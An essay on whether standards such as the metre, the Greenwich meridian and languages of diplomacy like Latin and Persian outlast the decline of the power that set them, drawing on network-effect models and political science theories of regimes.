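# Whether technical standards outlive the decline of the power that set them

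## What a standard is and why it might outlast its maker

A technical standard is a shared specification or rule that lets people, machines or institutions work together, or that sets a minimum level of safety or quality. For example, every bank card issuer makes cards of the same size and thickness and puts the magnetic strip in the same place, so a card from one bank works in another bank's machine. Units of measure, the lights that ships show at night, the wording of loan contracts and the language diplomats negotiate in are also standards in this sense.

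Many standards used worldwide originated with one state or company that dominated the activity. Victorian Britain is the usual example, for shipping, telegraph cables and finance. The Soviet Union wrote product standards for its neighbours' factories, and the United States set conditions for civil nuclear trade. Such dominance ends, and it is not obvious what then happens to the rules. Navigators everywhere still measure longitude from Greenwich, while much of central Europe has dropped the Soviet product standards. A handful of companies now write safety norms for the most capable AI systems, and nobody knows whether those norms would survive if the companies lost their lead.

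Standards bodies use the word more narrowly. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". *The 'Standard' in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* traces a further condition in World Trade Organization law, under which a standard is voluntary and a compulsory rule is called a "technical regulation". The distinction is useful to trade lawyers, but a history of standards has to cover both kinds of rule. Britain's limit on how heavily a merchant ship could load was law, and Greenwich was the zero line on British charts before any international conference voted on it.

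### The terms

A *coordination standard* is one that each user wants to keep as long as the others keep it. Paper size is an example. Most of the world prints on A4, but the United States uses the slightly shorter and wider Letter sheet. An office in Chicago has no reason to stock A4 while its printers, binders and customers all use Letter. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane calls such practices conventions, because people conform to them when others do, and the practice need not be the best available.

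A *costly rule* is one that each party would gain by breaking if it could do so without penalty. Keohane gives a useful example, though he uses it for another purpose. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing in a laundry's yard. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, and the soot does the laundry more than $20,000 of harm, but a self-interested factory owner will spend nothing unless a court orders it or someone pays him to. An order to stop the soot would be a costly rule for the factory, even if it benefited the street as a whole.

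One document can contain both a coordination standard and a costly rule. A car-safety regulation may specify which crash-test dummy to use, which is a matter of coordination, and also how well the car must protect it, which is a costly rule. American and European regulators specify dummies with different heights, weights and sensor positions, so manufacturers have to run two sets of tests.

Suppose one supermarket chain buys 60 of the 100 loads of vegetables that a town's growers sell, and has told them what size of crate to use. The chain is the *leading power*, meaning the state or company with the largest share of the activity that a standard governs at the time it sets the standard. Years later, the town has grown and the growers sell 200 loads, but the chain still buys 60, so its share has fallen from 60 per cent to 30. *Decline* means a lasting fall in share like this one, whether or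 not the leader also grows poorer. A rival that now buys more than the chain is the *successor*. The standard has *persisted* if growers generally still use the old crate, but if they have generally switched to another, the new one has *displaced* it.

### Network effects and switching costs

A *network effect* is the gain a user gets from each additional user of the same standard. Without a shared standard, users can lose that gain. In the Baltimore fire of 1904, crews came to help from Philadelphia, Washington and New York, but most stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes the episode but dates the fire to 1906. A *switching cost* is the burden on a user of changing from one standard to another, and it can be large. A common world plug would have obvious advantages, but Büthe and Mattli estimate that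 adopting one would take hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, the replacement of every socket in many countries.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two work together. Suppose every grower, haulier and shop in the town gains 10 if all the others use the same crate, and proportionately less if only some do. A rival crate folds flat, which is worth an extra 5 to its owner whatever crate other people use. Switching costs 2.

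| | One user keeps the old crate | One user changes to the folding crate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else changes | 10 | 0 + 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Everybody else changes | 0 | 10 + 5 − 2 = 13 |

A user who changes alone drops from 10 to 3. If all change together, each rises from 10 to 13. So each user would like the whole town to change but doesn't want to go first.

If a share *s* of the other users already have the folding crate, keeping the old crate is worth 10(1 − *s*) and changing is worth 10*s* + 5 − 2. The two are equal when 20*s* = 7, so *s* is 0.35. Users therefore have a reason to change only once more than 35 per cent of the others have done so.

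The supermarket chain is not part of this calculation, so the growers would go on packing in its crate even if it went bankrupt. This is the basic reason to expect a standard to outlast its maker, and it does not depend on loyalty or merit.

Newcomers change this result somewhat. A grower who is only now buying crates pays no switching cost, and so picks the folding one as soon as 10*s* + 5 is more than 10(1 − *s*), which happens at 25 per cent. A grower who already supplies the successor may arrive already using folding crates. In the town where trade doubled, if all the new trade comes in folding crates, *s* reaches one half even if no old user switches, and then the old users switch too. If the rival crate were no better than the old one, the old users would hold out until *s* reached 0.6, and the town would settle down with two crates, much as the world has with A4 and Letter paper. A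 leader's standards are therefore in more danger when outsiders with habits of their own outgrow it than when its own trade shrinks.

Economists disagree less about the trap than about how often people fall into it. Suppose users decide one after another, and each knows exactly what the others want. The last user, seeing that everyone else has changed, compares 13 with 0 and changes. The user before can foresee this, and so on back to the first, who therefore runs no risk by changing. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with complete information and identical preferences do not get stuck with an inferior standard. Without complete information, they can, a result Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, added that when a change has to be gradual, those who move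 early bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. They also found that the opposite can happen, which they call "excess momentum", when users rush to the new standard and strand those who own the old equipment.

Standards tend to persist, but organisation can overcome that tendency. A government or a treaty conference can set a day for everyone to switch, which the growers cannot easily do for themselves. The trap is usually called *lock-in*, and it also explains why companies fight so hard over new markets. According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, they cut prices and run introductory offers early so that they can profit from captive customers later.

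### A rule that costs something to obey

Suppose the chain also requires its growers to keep pesticide residues below a limit. Meeting the limit costs a grower 6 in labour and spoiled crop and brings the grower 2, perhaps through healthier soil. The chain stops buying from anyone it catches over the limit, which costs that grower 5. Growers obey grudgingly, because they lose 4 overall by obeying and 5 by disobeying.

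When the chain's market share halves, losing its business hurts the growers half as much, because the rest of the crop goes to other buyers. The penalty falls from 5 to 2.5, but obeying still costs 4 on balance, so the growers stop obeying. They would already have stopped well before that point, because the penalty drops below 4 once the chain has lost more than a fifth of its market share. A loss of that size would not have affected the crate standard.

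The rule could survive in three ways. Most directly, somebody else could add a penalty of more than 1.5. If the successor takes over the lost half of the trade and turns away the same growers, the total penalty returns to 5. The growers' own benefit could also rise. If shoppers pay enough extra for clean vegetables to raise it from 2 to more than 6, the limit needs no enforcement. Finally, some of the cost may already have been paid. If 4 of the 6 was a one-off payment for a better sprayer, a grower who has already bought it now spends 2 to get 2 and has no reason to stop. A grower starting out next year still faces the full cost of 6, so here too newcomers are the most likely to ignore the limit.

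In international trade, the equivalent of the chain's threat is a *market-access condition*, a rule that foreigners must obey to trade with or enter the rule-setter's territory. According to Büthe and Mattli, producers who want one design for their worldwide output build to the requirements of the most desirable market, so its rule becomes the *de facto* standard in places where it has no legal force. This gives a costly rule a little of the persistence of a crate size, since a second production line costs money too. The strength of this effect depends on the industry, and it would be rash to rely on it.

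*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) quotes the political scientist Duncan Snidal's observation that adding players to a coordination game does not impede cooperation "to nearly the same extent" as it does in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. So when several middling powers replace one leader, rules that each power would gain by breaking are more at risk than coordination standards.

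### Keohane, Krasner, and Mattli and Büthe

Three conflicting theories from political science bear on what happens next. Keohane, who thought American dominance had already ended, wrote about the economic institutions that the United States built after 1945, mainly the International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). He called such arrangements *regimes*, meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge. He asked whether regimes need a *hegemon*, a state strong enough to make the rules and enforce them.

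His answer is that a regime is harder to set up than to keep going. Governments find it hard to strike even bargains that would help them all, because no court will enforce the deal and each side knows its own intentions better than the other's. Similarly, a used-car buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will not pay full price for either. A regime eases this problem because officials meet regularly, learn what their counterparts are likely to do, and have a written rule to judge conduct by. But the same suspicion and ignorance that make a regime useful also make it hard to set up, and doing so may take a hegemon or a sudden crisis. Once the regime exists, officials already have the contacts and information, so much less is needed to keep it going.

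Keohane supports this with economist Oliver Williamson's model of an industry with only a few sellers. The model has two stable levels of cooperation, one high and one low, and firms need far better conditions to reach the high level than to stay there. He also points to sunk costs. Members may keep a regime that they would all now design somewhat differently, because they have already invested in it and replacing it would take new investment. He therefore expected a long lag between American decline and any breakdown of the postwar rules.

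His argument is more cautious about rules that are costly to follow. Retaliation is expensive for whoever carries it out, and he notes that GATT's members had used the treaty's retaliation clause only once, to no effect. He relies more on reputation and on the links between issues. A government that breaks the rules to protect its makers of nuts and bolts may find foreign markets closing to its semiconductors. In the growers' example, reputation would have to make up the missing 1.5.

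His own evidence is mixed. Protection increased in textiles and steel during the 1970s, but the industrialised countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83 and otherwise grew faster than their output. Governments that wanted protection often negotiated "voluntary" export limits with their trading partners, which got round GATT without openly breaching it. They did not fully comply with the rules, but they still thought it worth the trouble to avoid an open breach.

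Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, asked what he had got right and what he had missed in the argument he first published 31 years earlier. He had argued that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules, and that its "egoism" would make it less willing to invest in leadership, but that cooperation could persist, although others had predicted a new era of conflict.

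The economist DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, thinks Keohane dated American decline too early. By his account, American capacity to lead was rising when Keohane's book appeared and did not fall below its 1970s level until the election of 2016. If so, the survival of the postwar institutions through the 1980s and 1990s is weak evidence for Keohane's theory that institutions can outlast the decline of the leading power, because the United States was still leading. The disagreement is partly about how to measure decline. A country's share of trade or shipping can fall for decades while its capacity to organise others holds up, but defining decline by share at least lets anyone check it against figures.

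Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines the same kind of institution as Keohane, but its governments recognize the deals that would benefit all of them and fight over which one to choose, while Keohane's fail to reach such deals. Krasner places these deals on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Any point on it beats having no agreement, but one point suits the French and another the Americans, and relative bargaining power decides which they choose. When power shifts, usually because of a new technology, the losers reopen the question.

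Krasner's cases are radio, telecommunications and remote sensing. Where states disagreed on principles and power was very unequal, as in radio broadcasting, no regime formed and powerful states did as they pleased. The allocation of the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s, because states mainly wanted to avoid interfering with one another. Later the question became how much each state got, and new interests and capabilities produced new arrangements. Krasner says the earlier institutional choices "had not imposed much constraint", which is hard to reconcile with Keohane. In a rejoinder 24 years later, *The United States and China*, he still held that power "remains the single most potent factor" in explaining international regimes.

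The two are closer on simple coordination, since Krasner agrees that it causes little conflict and that states need regimes to achieve it. They disagree about standards that benefit one side more than the other. If the folding crate were better by 5 for everyone, the town would only have to settle when to switch. If it were better by 5 for the successor's growers and worse by 5 for the old chain's, the town would fight over whether to switch, and Krasner would expect the bigger buyer to win.

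Mattli and Büthe doubt that size decides even that. They start from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies that together produce about 80 per cent of all international product standards. Committees of experts draft each standard in stages, and they reopen a finished stage only if the members reject the whole draft. Each member country has one vote at the end. Influence therefore goes to those who hear of a project early and arrive with a single, technically argued position. European countries usually have one national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes on news of projects and collects views. The United States has several dozen large general standards organisations and several hundred specialised ones, which compete with one another and earn part of their income by selling their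 own standards. Mattli and Büthe call the fit between the national and international systems *institutional complementarity*, and they regard Europe's advantage as largely an accident of history.

They tested the idea by surveying firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. By the public enquiry stage, a firm's last chance to affect the text, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew of a new standard that concerned them, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of American firms. With export orientation, size and other differences held constant, European firms were 11.5 percentage points less likely than American firms to be involved rarely or never. Firms on both sides seldom asked their governments to step in. The United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so a theory based on power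 alone does not explain the gap.

The survey relies on firms' own reports from one period, and it compares two rich economies, neither in steep decline. It also concerns private standards bodies. Büthe and Mattli allow that military and economic resources arguably do determine the result when governments bargain with each other, which is the setting Krasner studied. Although they do not draw this conclusion, their theory implies that a former leader with a well-run national standards body could keep its influence over new standards for a good while after its market had shrunk, while a successor with a huge market and a disorderly system might wait years to gain that influence.

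World Trade Organization rules oblige members to base their technical regulations on international standards whenever possible, and developing countries including India and Brazil increasingly do so. American firms then have to follow ISO's standards or lose those markets. Because many countries enforce such a standard, the decline of any one of them removes only part of the penalty for ignoring it.

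### Four questions for each case

Whether a standard is likely to outlast its maker depends on the kind of rule it is. The worked examples give opposite predictions for a crate size and a residue limit. Most real standards mix the two kinds, so each clause has to be classified separately where possible.

It matters who owned the standard when its maker declined. A state that still controls its own standard can change it, neglect it or use it as a weapon. A *common body*, meaning a treaty organisation or standards body that owns and revises a standard on behalf of many members, can keep it up to date without the founder. The date of the handover matters too, because several leading powers gave up their standards while they were still strong, and we can learn little from those cases about what a declining owner can hold on to.

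A coordination standard doesn't necessarily need anyone to enforce it. For a rule that is burdensome to follow, one needs to know who could impose the penalty and, at least roughly, whether their market or navy was still large enough for the penalty to hurt.

The successor's wishes are the hardest of the four to document. The successor may have liked the old standard, profited from it, or had its own, which it had already taught to half the newcomers. A government that wanted a change has usually left speeches and draft treaties, but one that was content with the old standard may have left no record, so it is easy to mistake its contentment for weakness.

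## Units and longitude: the metre, the foot and the Greenwich meridian

Units of length and the prime meridian are almost pure coordination standards. France launched the metre, and Britain spread imperial units and the Greenwich meridian, each while it was among the strongest states in the world. Both countries have since lost that position, but almost every country still uses the metre and the Greenwich meridian. The foot has lost its legal standing in most of the former British Empire and is now used mainly in the United States and in airliner cockpits.

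### The metre

The French revolutionary government adopted the metric system in 1795 to replace hundreds of measures that varied from town to town. Its scientists defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator, hoping that a unit taken from the earth would belong to no nation. In 1799 scientists from Denmark, Spain and several Italian, Swiss and Dutch republics came to Paris to check the calculations, but British and American scientists took no part.

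Conquest was a poor way to spread the metric system. According to the sociologist Hector Vera's *The Social Life of Measures* (2011), French officials brought it to Piedmont, Lombardy, Geneva and Belgium around 1800, but made only some headway in the larger cities and very little elsewhere. When the armies left, the new authorities restored the old measures, at least for a few years. Napoleon also compromised in France, where in 1812 he allowed shopkeepers to sell by a "pound" of exactly 500 grams and a *toise* (the old French fathom) of exactly two metres, divided into halves, quarters and thirds instead of tenths. A later law ended the compromise and made the metric system compulsory from 1 January 1840, 45 years after its creation.

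The wider spread came later. Vera dated the first law that made the system compulsory in each of 196 countries, and marked those that received it as colonies or as part of a larger state that they afterwards left. His dates give these counts:

| Period | Countries going metric | By their own decision | As colonies | As part of a state they later left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1795–1850 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
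| 1851–1900 | 54 | 31 | 15 | 8 |
| 1901–1950 | 53 | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| 1951–2000 | 75 | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 189 | 125 | 38 | 26 |

If French power peaked with Napoleon's empire, every adoption of the metre except France's own came after the peak. If it peaked on the eve of the war with Prussia in 1870, 165 of the 189 adoptions came afterwards, and in 104 of those the country chose the metre for itself.

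These totals need some care because Vera uses the borders of 2010, so one Soviet reform counts as fifteen countries. He also dates adoption by law, which came long before people changed their habits. Mexico passed its law in 1857 but did not enforce it until 1896. A census in the 1930s found rural Mexicans still using more than 200 older units, according to Vera's essay on Mexico in *Metrication status and history*, a page by the US Metric Association (USMA), which lobbies for the metric system.

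A third of the 189 countries never chose the metre. France ruled 18 of the 38 that received it as colonies, and Portugal, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands ruled most of the others. But Vera found no former colony that dropped it after independence, even where governments were changing much else. Azerbaijan switched alphabets in the year it left the Soviet Union, and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi renamed the months, but both kept the metre, which Italy had brought to Libya.

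The countries that chose the metric system voluntarily often did so just after an upheaval. China adopted it around the fall of the Qing dynasty, Russia a year after the October Revolution and Italy in the year of its unification, while Colombia and Mexico adopted it along with new liberal constitutions. A government rewriting its taxes and land registers has a use for uniform measures, and it can set a date for the change. Latin American countries made 16 of the 35 voluntary adoptions outside France in the nineteenth century, and neither French troops nor a border with France explains them.

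Network effects also contributed to metric adoption. Of the 114 voluntary adopters that had a metric neighbour when they changed, 62 did so within five years of that neighbour. Some of this clustering has simpler causes, since whole regions became independent at about the same time and neighbours sometimes signed a joint agreement to change.

France's defeat in 1871 might have led to competing versions of the metre. The Prussian-led German states, the power that succeeded France, wanted the metre and had written it into law in 1868, but the bar that fixed its length was in Paris. In 1867 a conference of geodesists (scientists who measure the shape of the earth) in Berlin had asked for a new European bar and a European bureau to look after it. France responded with an international commission. According to Wikipedia's *Metre Convention*, war broke out two weeks before governments were due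 to meet in Paris in July 1870. The delegates who came, none of them German, agreed to meet again once everyone could attend, and the new French republic reissued the invitations in 1872.

Seventeen states, including France and Germany, signed the treaty on 20 May 1875. The treaty was meant to create the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), as the bureau's *The Metre Convention* explains. Physics World's *The evolution of the metre* describes the bureau as a means of reconciling France and Germany after the war, and heise online's *Numbers, please! The three original German meters* names a German, Wilhelm Foerster, as the treaty's architect. Member states drew lots for copies of the new platinum-iridium bar, and Berlin got number 18 and Munich number 7.

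So France gave up sole control after it had been defeated, and it kept the bureau just outside Paris. The treaty can explain only part of the metre's later success, because Germany and ten Latin American countries had adopted the system before anyone signed. Countries can also use the metre without belonging to the bureau. BIPM (2026) counted 67 member states in June 2026, and well over a hundred metric countries remain outside the full membership. Peru, an original signatory that had dropped out, rejoined in August 2026, and in October the members passed a resolution on universal adherence to the treaty, listed in BIPM's *The 28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026).

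The treaty gave Germany a reason not to make its own metre, and it gave all the members a body that could revise the standard without French permission. They replaced the old French bar in 1889, then redefined the metre by a wavelength of light in 1960 and by the speed of light in 1983, without noticeably affecting everyday measurement.

Merit is harder to weigh, but decimal time offers a useful comparison. The Revolutionary government that introduced the metre also divided the day into ten hours of a hundred minutes each, in a law that lasted 17 months. Critics complained about the price of new clocks and the confusion of the public, but Vera points out that the metre survived both objections. He finds more force in another argument of the time, that counting the hours was not a commercial activity that the police could regulate. Decimal time probably also failed because it solved no existing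 confusion. The hour was already the same in every French town, whereas the pound could differ from one town to another. If so, the metre's merit counted for most against a jumble of local units, and for much less against a rival that was itself uniform.

### The foot

Britain had such a rival in the *imperial system*. In 1824 it consolidated its measures into this single improved set, which it then spread through its empire. Vera therefore regards Britain as a challenger to the metre as well as a late convert. He says that by 1950 every country used one of the two systems.

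Governments elsewhere in the empire were less attached to the foot than London was. At the Colonial Conference of 1902, New Zealand, Australia, the Cape Colony and several others spoke for the metric system, and the colonial premiers passed a resolution in favour of it, but the British government did not act on it. In India, campaigners for decimal measures failed because colonial officials preferred to wait until Britain changed. India went metric in 1954, seven years after independence. Every other British colony that became independent after 1945, except Myanmar, has also passed a metric law, on average about seven years after independence. Here the standard did not outlive the decline of the power that set it, because in much of the empire the foot had depended on the British government's refusal to give it up.

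At home, Britain had much the same problem as the vegetable growers. The House of Commons had come within five votes of making the metric system compulsory in 1871. An official report in 1950 judged it the better system and predicted that it would eventually prevail. But the report advised Britain to wait for its main trading partners, the Commonwealth and North America, many of which were waiting for Britain.

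Trade and industry broke the deadlock. A 1963 survey by the British Standards Institution found that a significant majority of industry favoured changing to metric, and in 1965 the government announced its support for completing the change within ten years. Vera connects the decision with Britain's wish to take a fuller part in the European Common Market, whose members all measured in metres. Once Britain had moved, the rest of the Commonwealth had little reason to wait. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania changed by joint declaration in 1967, Australia and New Zealand followed in 1969, and the Caribbean Community decided in the same year to move as a group. Agreeing to change together meant that no country had to go first.

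Britain itself has only partly adopted the metric system. A Conservative government dissolved the Metrication Board in 1980, and according to the British account in USMA, further steps came only after European directives required them in 1989 and 1991. Road signs still show miles. Older units survive in daily life well after a government has repealed them, and someone who buys petrol by the litre may still give their height in feet.

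The American foot has a separate history because the United States left the empire before the imperial system existed. Americans kept using the eighteenth-century English wine gallon after British rule ended, and continued to use it after Britain replaced its old gallons in 1824. As a result, the American gallon is about a sixth smaller than the British one.

The United States never quite rejected the metre either. It made the metric system legal in 1866 and signed the Metre Convention in 1875. Since 1959, under an agreement with Britain and four Commonwealth countries, it has defined the foot as exactly 0.3048 metres, so American tape measures depend on the metre. Congress passed a Metric Conversion Act in 1975, as the Commonwealth was changing over, but the act made conversion voluntary and set no deadline, and its coordinating board closed in 1982.

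America held out against the metre when Britain did not, partly because nobody set a date for switching, and without one no firm wanted to go first. Congress probably never set a date because the American home market was so large.

British firms sold much of their output to countries that had gone metric or were about to, but most American firms sold mainly to other Americans. They had little to gain from matching foreign units, and refitting every workshop would have cost them a good deal. Canada's experience fits this explanation. Its government aimed to convert the whole country by 1980 and succeeded with electricity, medicine and the grain trade, but house-building stayed in feet and inches. According to the Canadian account in USMA, small and medium firms are expected to convert when their American competitors do. Joining Mexico and Canada in a free-trade area in 1994 did not lead the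 United States to convert either.

Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets the units for international flying in Annex 5 to its founding treaty. The annex makes metric units standard and allows the foot for altitude, the nautical mile for distance and the knot for speed only as temporary alternatives. These alternatives are supposed to end on dates listed in the annex, but according to the fifth edition, published in 2010, no dates have been established.

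A gradual change from feet to metres would be dangerous in aviation, because aircraft keep apart by flying at agreed heights, and a pilot who reads metres as feet may fly into another aircraft's path. In 1983 an Air Canada airliner ran out of fuel in mid-flight because staff had calculated its load in pounds instead of kilograms while Canada was converting to metric. Pilots and controllers share the foot much as they share English, which makes both hard to replace. In 2011 Russia, metric since 1918, changed its high-altitude flight levels from metres to feet to match its neighbours.

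### The Greenwich meridian

Some units of length are more convenient than others, but any line of longitude works equally well as the prime meridian. By the early 1880s mariners used at least eleven different prime meridians. The United States invited governments to meet in Washington in October 1884 to choose one, and delegates from 25 countries took part.

The American delegate Lewis Rutherfurd proposed Greenwich. His colleague William Sampson, a naval officer, argued from cost. He estimated that the engraved plates for charts based on Greenwich had cost about three quarters of what all the world's chart plates had cost, and at least ten million dollars. Sandford Fleming, who represented Canada in the British delegation, produced figures for shipping:

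| Zero line | Share of ships (%) | Share of tonnage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwich | 65 | 72 |
| Paris | 10 | 8 |
| Cadiz | 5 | 3 |
| Naples | 4 | 4 |
| All others | 16 | 13 |

The British Admiralty sold more than 157,000 charts in 1883, and about a fifth of its sales around that time went to foreign governments or their agents. France alone had bought some 35,000 since 1877. The North American railways also set their clocks by Greenwich in 1883, and their managers said they did not want any meridian that would upset the arrangement.

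The French delegates wanted a neutral meridian rather than Paris. The astronomer Jules Janssen suggested a line through the Bering Strait or near the Azores, and reminded the conference that France had given up its own royal foot when it created the metre. He also warned that a neutral line could become a national one. French scholars had chosen the island of Ferro, in the Canaries, as a neutral zero in the 1630s, but a French geographer later rounded its position to exactly 20 degrees west of Paris. This in effect made it the Paris meridian, and the English never adopted it. Cleveland Abbe, an American meteorologist, replied that the metre was no more neutral than Greenwich, since any other nation measuring the earth would have got a slightly different length. Janssen conceded that the metre bar in the Paris archives reflected a French error.

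The conference rejected a neutral line by 21 votes to 3. Before the vote on Greenwich, Albert Lefaivre, Janssen's colleague in the French delegation, argued that the choice rested on Britain's ships and trade, and that "nothing is so transitory and fugitive as power and riches". Greenwich then won by 21 votes to 1, with San Domingo against and France and Brazil abstaining, though the conference's final record gives 22 in favour.

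Some countries voted for Greenwich as part of a bargain over the metric system. The year before, at a geodetic conference in Rome, a report had suggested that Britain should repay France's sacrifice by favouring the metric system and joining the Metre Convention. In Washington, Spain accepted Greenwich and expressed the hope that Britain and the United States would go metric. A British delegate announced that his country was joining the Convention, but he did not promise to make metric units compulsory.

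Lefaivre was right that British power would decline, but wrong that the Greenwich meridian would lose its place as a result. In 1884 Britain's merchant fleet was larger than all the others combined, by the French delegation's own figures. It is now a small part of the world's shipping, yet no later maritime power has tried to move the prime meridian. The United States had the least reason to, since it had proposed Greenwich itself and its charts already used the line. A change would have meant re-engraving them for the sake of national prestige.

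Most European countries set their clocks by Greenwich within ten years of the conference, though its resolutions were not binding. France held out longest among the larger powers, until 1911. Its law that year defined French time as Paris mean time less nine minutes and 21 seconds. This equals Greenwich mean time, but the law did not mention Greenwich. The wording lasted until 1978.

By then France was running much of the system it had refused to vote for. In 1912 it called a conference about the small differences in time between observatories, which led after the First World War to an International Time Bureau in Paris. In 1988 the bureau's work passed to two international bodies. BIPM took over the atomic time scale, and a new service, now called the International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service, became responsible for measuring the earth's rotation and maintaining the zero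 of longitude. Britain closed the Royal Greenwich Observatory in 1998 without affecting navigation.

The zero meridian shown by satellite receivers lies about 102 metres east of the brass strip at Greenwich. The Victorian astronomers levelled their telescope by local gravity, which at Greenwich does not point exactly at the earth's centre. Satellites orbit that centre, so when the time bureau drew up a worldwide reference system in the 1980s, it had to let the line on the ground move to keep astronomical time continuous. The offset is too small to matter on a ship's chart.

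Merit therefore had almost nothing to do with the choice of Greenwich. The physicist Sir William Thomson, who spoke in its favour as a guest at the conference, said that no meridian was more scientific than another. Greenwich was already so widely used that the choice was settled before the delegates met, and the common bodies took over an established standard. The metre depended on its common body at an earlier stage, when a victorious rival was using a bar that it did not control.

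Common ownership also allows the members to loosen a standard's tie to its place of origin. Since 1972 the world's clocks have run on atomic time, with an occasional *leap second* to keep them within 0.9 seconds of time measured by the earth's rotation at the Greenwich line. 罗 (2026) reported in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that BIPM's member states voted on 15 October 2026 to raise that limit to a full hour from 20 May 2027. Leap seconds had disturbed power grids, telecommunications and transport systems, and recent changes in the earth's rotation threatened to require the first negative one. Under the new limit, clocks can run for centuries without adjustment, drifting slowly from solar time at Greenwich, while longitude still starts from the line 102 metres east of the brass strip.

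## Languages of diplomacy, trade and administration

Like a unit of length, a shared language becomes more useful as more people use it, but it takes years to learn and usually no treaty body owns it. The linguist Nicholas Ostler (2012), in *The Last Lingua Franca*, defines a *lingua franca* as a language that people learn deliberately for some purpose, unlike the mother tongue they pick up as children. Empire, trade and missionary religion have created most of them. Ostler argues that history shows they are not permanent, although their users tend to think they are.

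In his book, Nicholas Ostler gives three ways in which lingua francas end. Phillipson's critical review, *Nicholas Ostler* (2011), lists them as ruin, relegation and resignation. Ruin is the collapse of the trade or economy that gave people a reason to learn the language. Relegation is a decision to stop using it, usually made by a government. Resignation is slower, and happens when the group that established the language loses its importance in society. A lingua franca can also survive for a time if people find a new purpose for it or begin to raise their children in it.

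### Latin

Educated Europeans went on writing to one another in Latin for more than a thousand years after the western Roman Empire ended in 476. The Catholic Church took over from the imperial government in teaching and requiring Latin. Priests needed it for the Mass, and universities lectured and examined in it. Ostler counts seventeen centuries of general use, and treats the move from Empire to Church as the standard example of a language gaining a new purpose.

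Only written Latin lasted this long. Horobin (2015) notes in *What will the English language be like in 100 years?* that spoken Latin kept changing until it had become French, Spanish, Italian and their relatives. Schools taught the written form from old books, which kept it from changing.

Governments and authors then gave up Latin one use at a time. The French king ordered his courts to use French in 1539, England's courts dropped Latin in 1733, and Hungary kept it as an official language until 1844. Newton published the *Principia* in Latin in 1687 and the *Opticks* in English in 1704. Ostler classes Latin's disappearance as resignation but finds it hard to explain, because no single language replaced it. Printing probably contributed. In *Tongues Twisted*, a review of Ostler's book, Marsh writes that printers at first seemed likely to secure Latin's lead with standardised textbooks, but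 the growing middle classes wanted novels and pamphlets in their own languages. Latin may have had as many readers in 1650 as in 1500, but they made up a smaller share of all readers, because most new readers had never learned it.

### Persian

Persian had already outlived several sponsors before Britain removed it from the Indian courts. It gave way to Arabic for some 300 years after the Arab conquest of Persia. Turkic conquerors from Central Asia then adopted it as the language of refined government, and Muslim rulers from the Balkans to Bengal used it for most of the next thousand years. In India, the Mughal emperors made it the language of record. The historian Sumit Guha, whose work the University of Michigan's *In and out of Persian* (2024) discusses, finds that families of scribes who were present when a new state set up its offices tended to keep the posts for generations, and their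 language stayed in use with them.

The East India Company took over the revenues of Bengal in 1765, as Mughal power declined. It kept the existing clerks and continued to use Persian, and Guha credits the Company with bringing the language to its widest use in the subcontinent.

Chandra, in *Emergence of English and Urdu as Court Language*, describes how Persian lost its place in the courts. English judges needed translations of Persian records, which made justice slower and more expensive, and most litigants could not follow the proceedings. In the 1830s the Company's directors in London, hoping to cut the cost of the courts, asked for a change. The government in India consulted its officials, who were divided. Of 63 in the Bengal Presidency, 30 wanted to keep Persian, 24 preferred the local vernaculars, five preferred Urdu and four preferred English. In the North-Western Provinces, 33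 favoured Hindustani and 29 opposed it. The senior courts of both regions wanted to keep Persian, and the one in Calcutta calculated that writing a record in Hindi or Bengali took at least a third longer than in Persian.

The Governor-General, Lord Auckland, decided against keeping Persian, pointing out that England's courts had discarded bad Latin and Norman French. Act XXIX of 1837 let him drop any regulation that required Persian. Historians often connect the change with Thomas Macaulay's 1835 minute on Indian education, but Shah (2022) notes in *Reordering languages* that Macaulay attacked Sanskrit and Arabic and never mentioned Persian.

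Urdu, written in Persian script, replaced Persian in most of the North-Western Provinces, and the vernaculars replaced it in Bengal's district courts. English came in later, when the senior court at Calcutta allowed lawyers to plead in it whenever both sides understood it and agreed. Each pair of lawyers could therefore switch independently, and by 1853 an official told a parliamentary committee in London that English had become the rule in that court and Hindustani the exception. Scroll.in reports that Persian words still fill Indian land records and tax documents, despite several attempts to purge them.

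Marsh cites Persian as proof that a government can easily displace a lingua franca, and adds the example of the Soviet republics of Central Asia, where officials taught the regional languages at Persian's expense. This conclusion seems too general. In British India, the government was the largest employer of people who wrote Persian and the main reason to learn it, so its order was nearly enough by itself to displace the language. A government has much less power over a language that its citizens also need for trade abroad.

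### French

European diplomats wrote most of their treaties in French from the eighteenth century, including some that followed French defeats and some that did not involve France. The powers that defeated Napoleon drew up the Final Act of the Congress of Vienna in French in 1815, though they reserved the right to use other languages later. In 1905, 35 years after Prussia ended France's military lead on the continent, Russia and Japan made peace in the United States. They signed English and French texts and agreed that the French one would prevail in a dispute.

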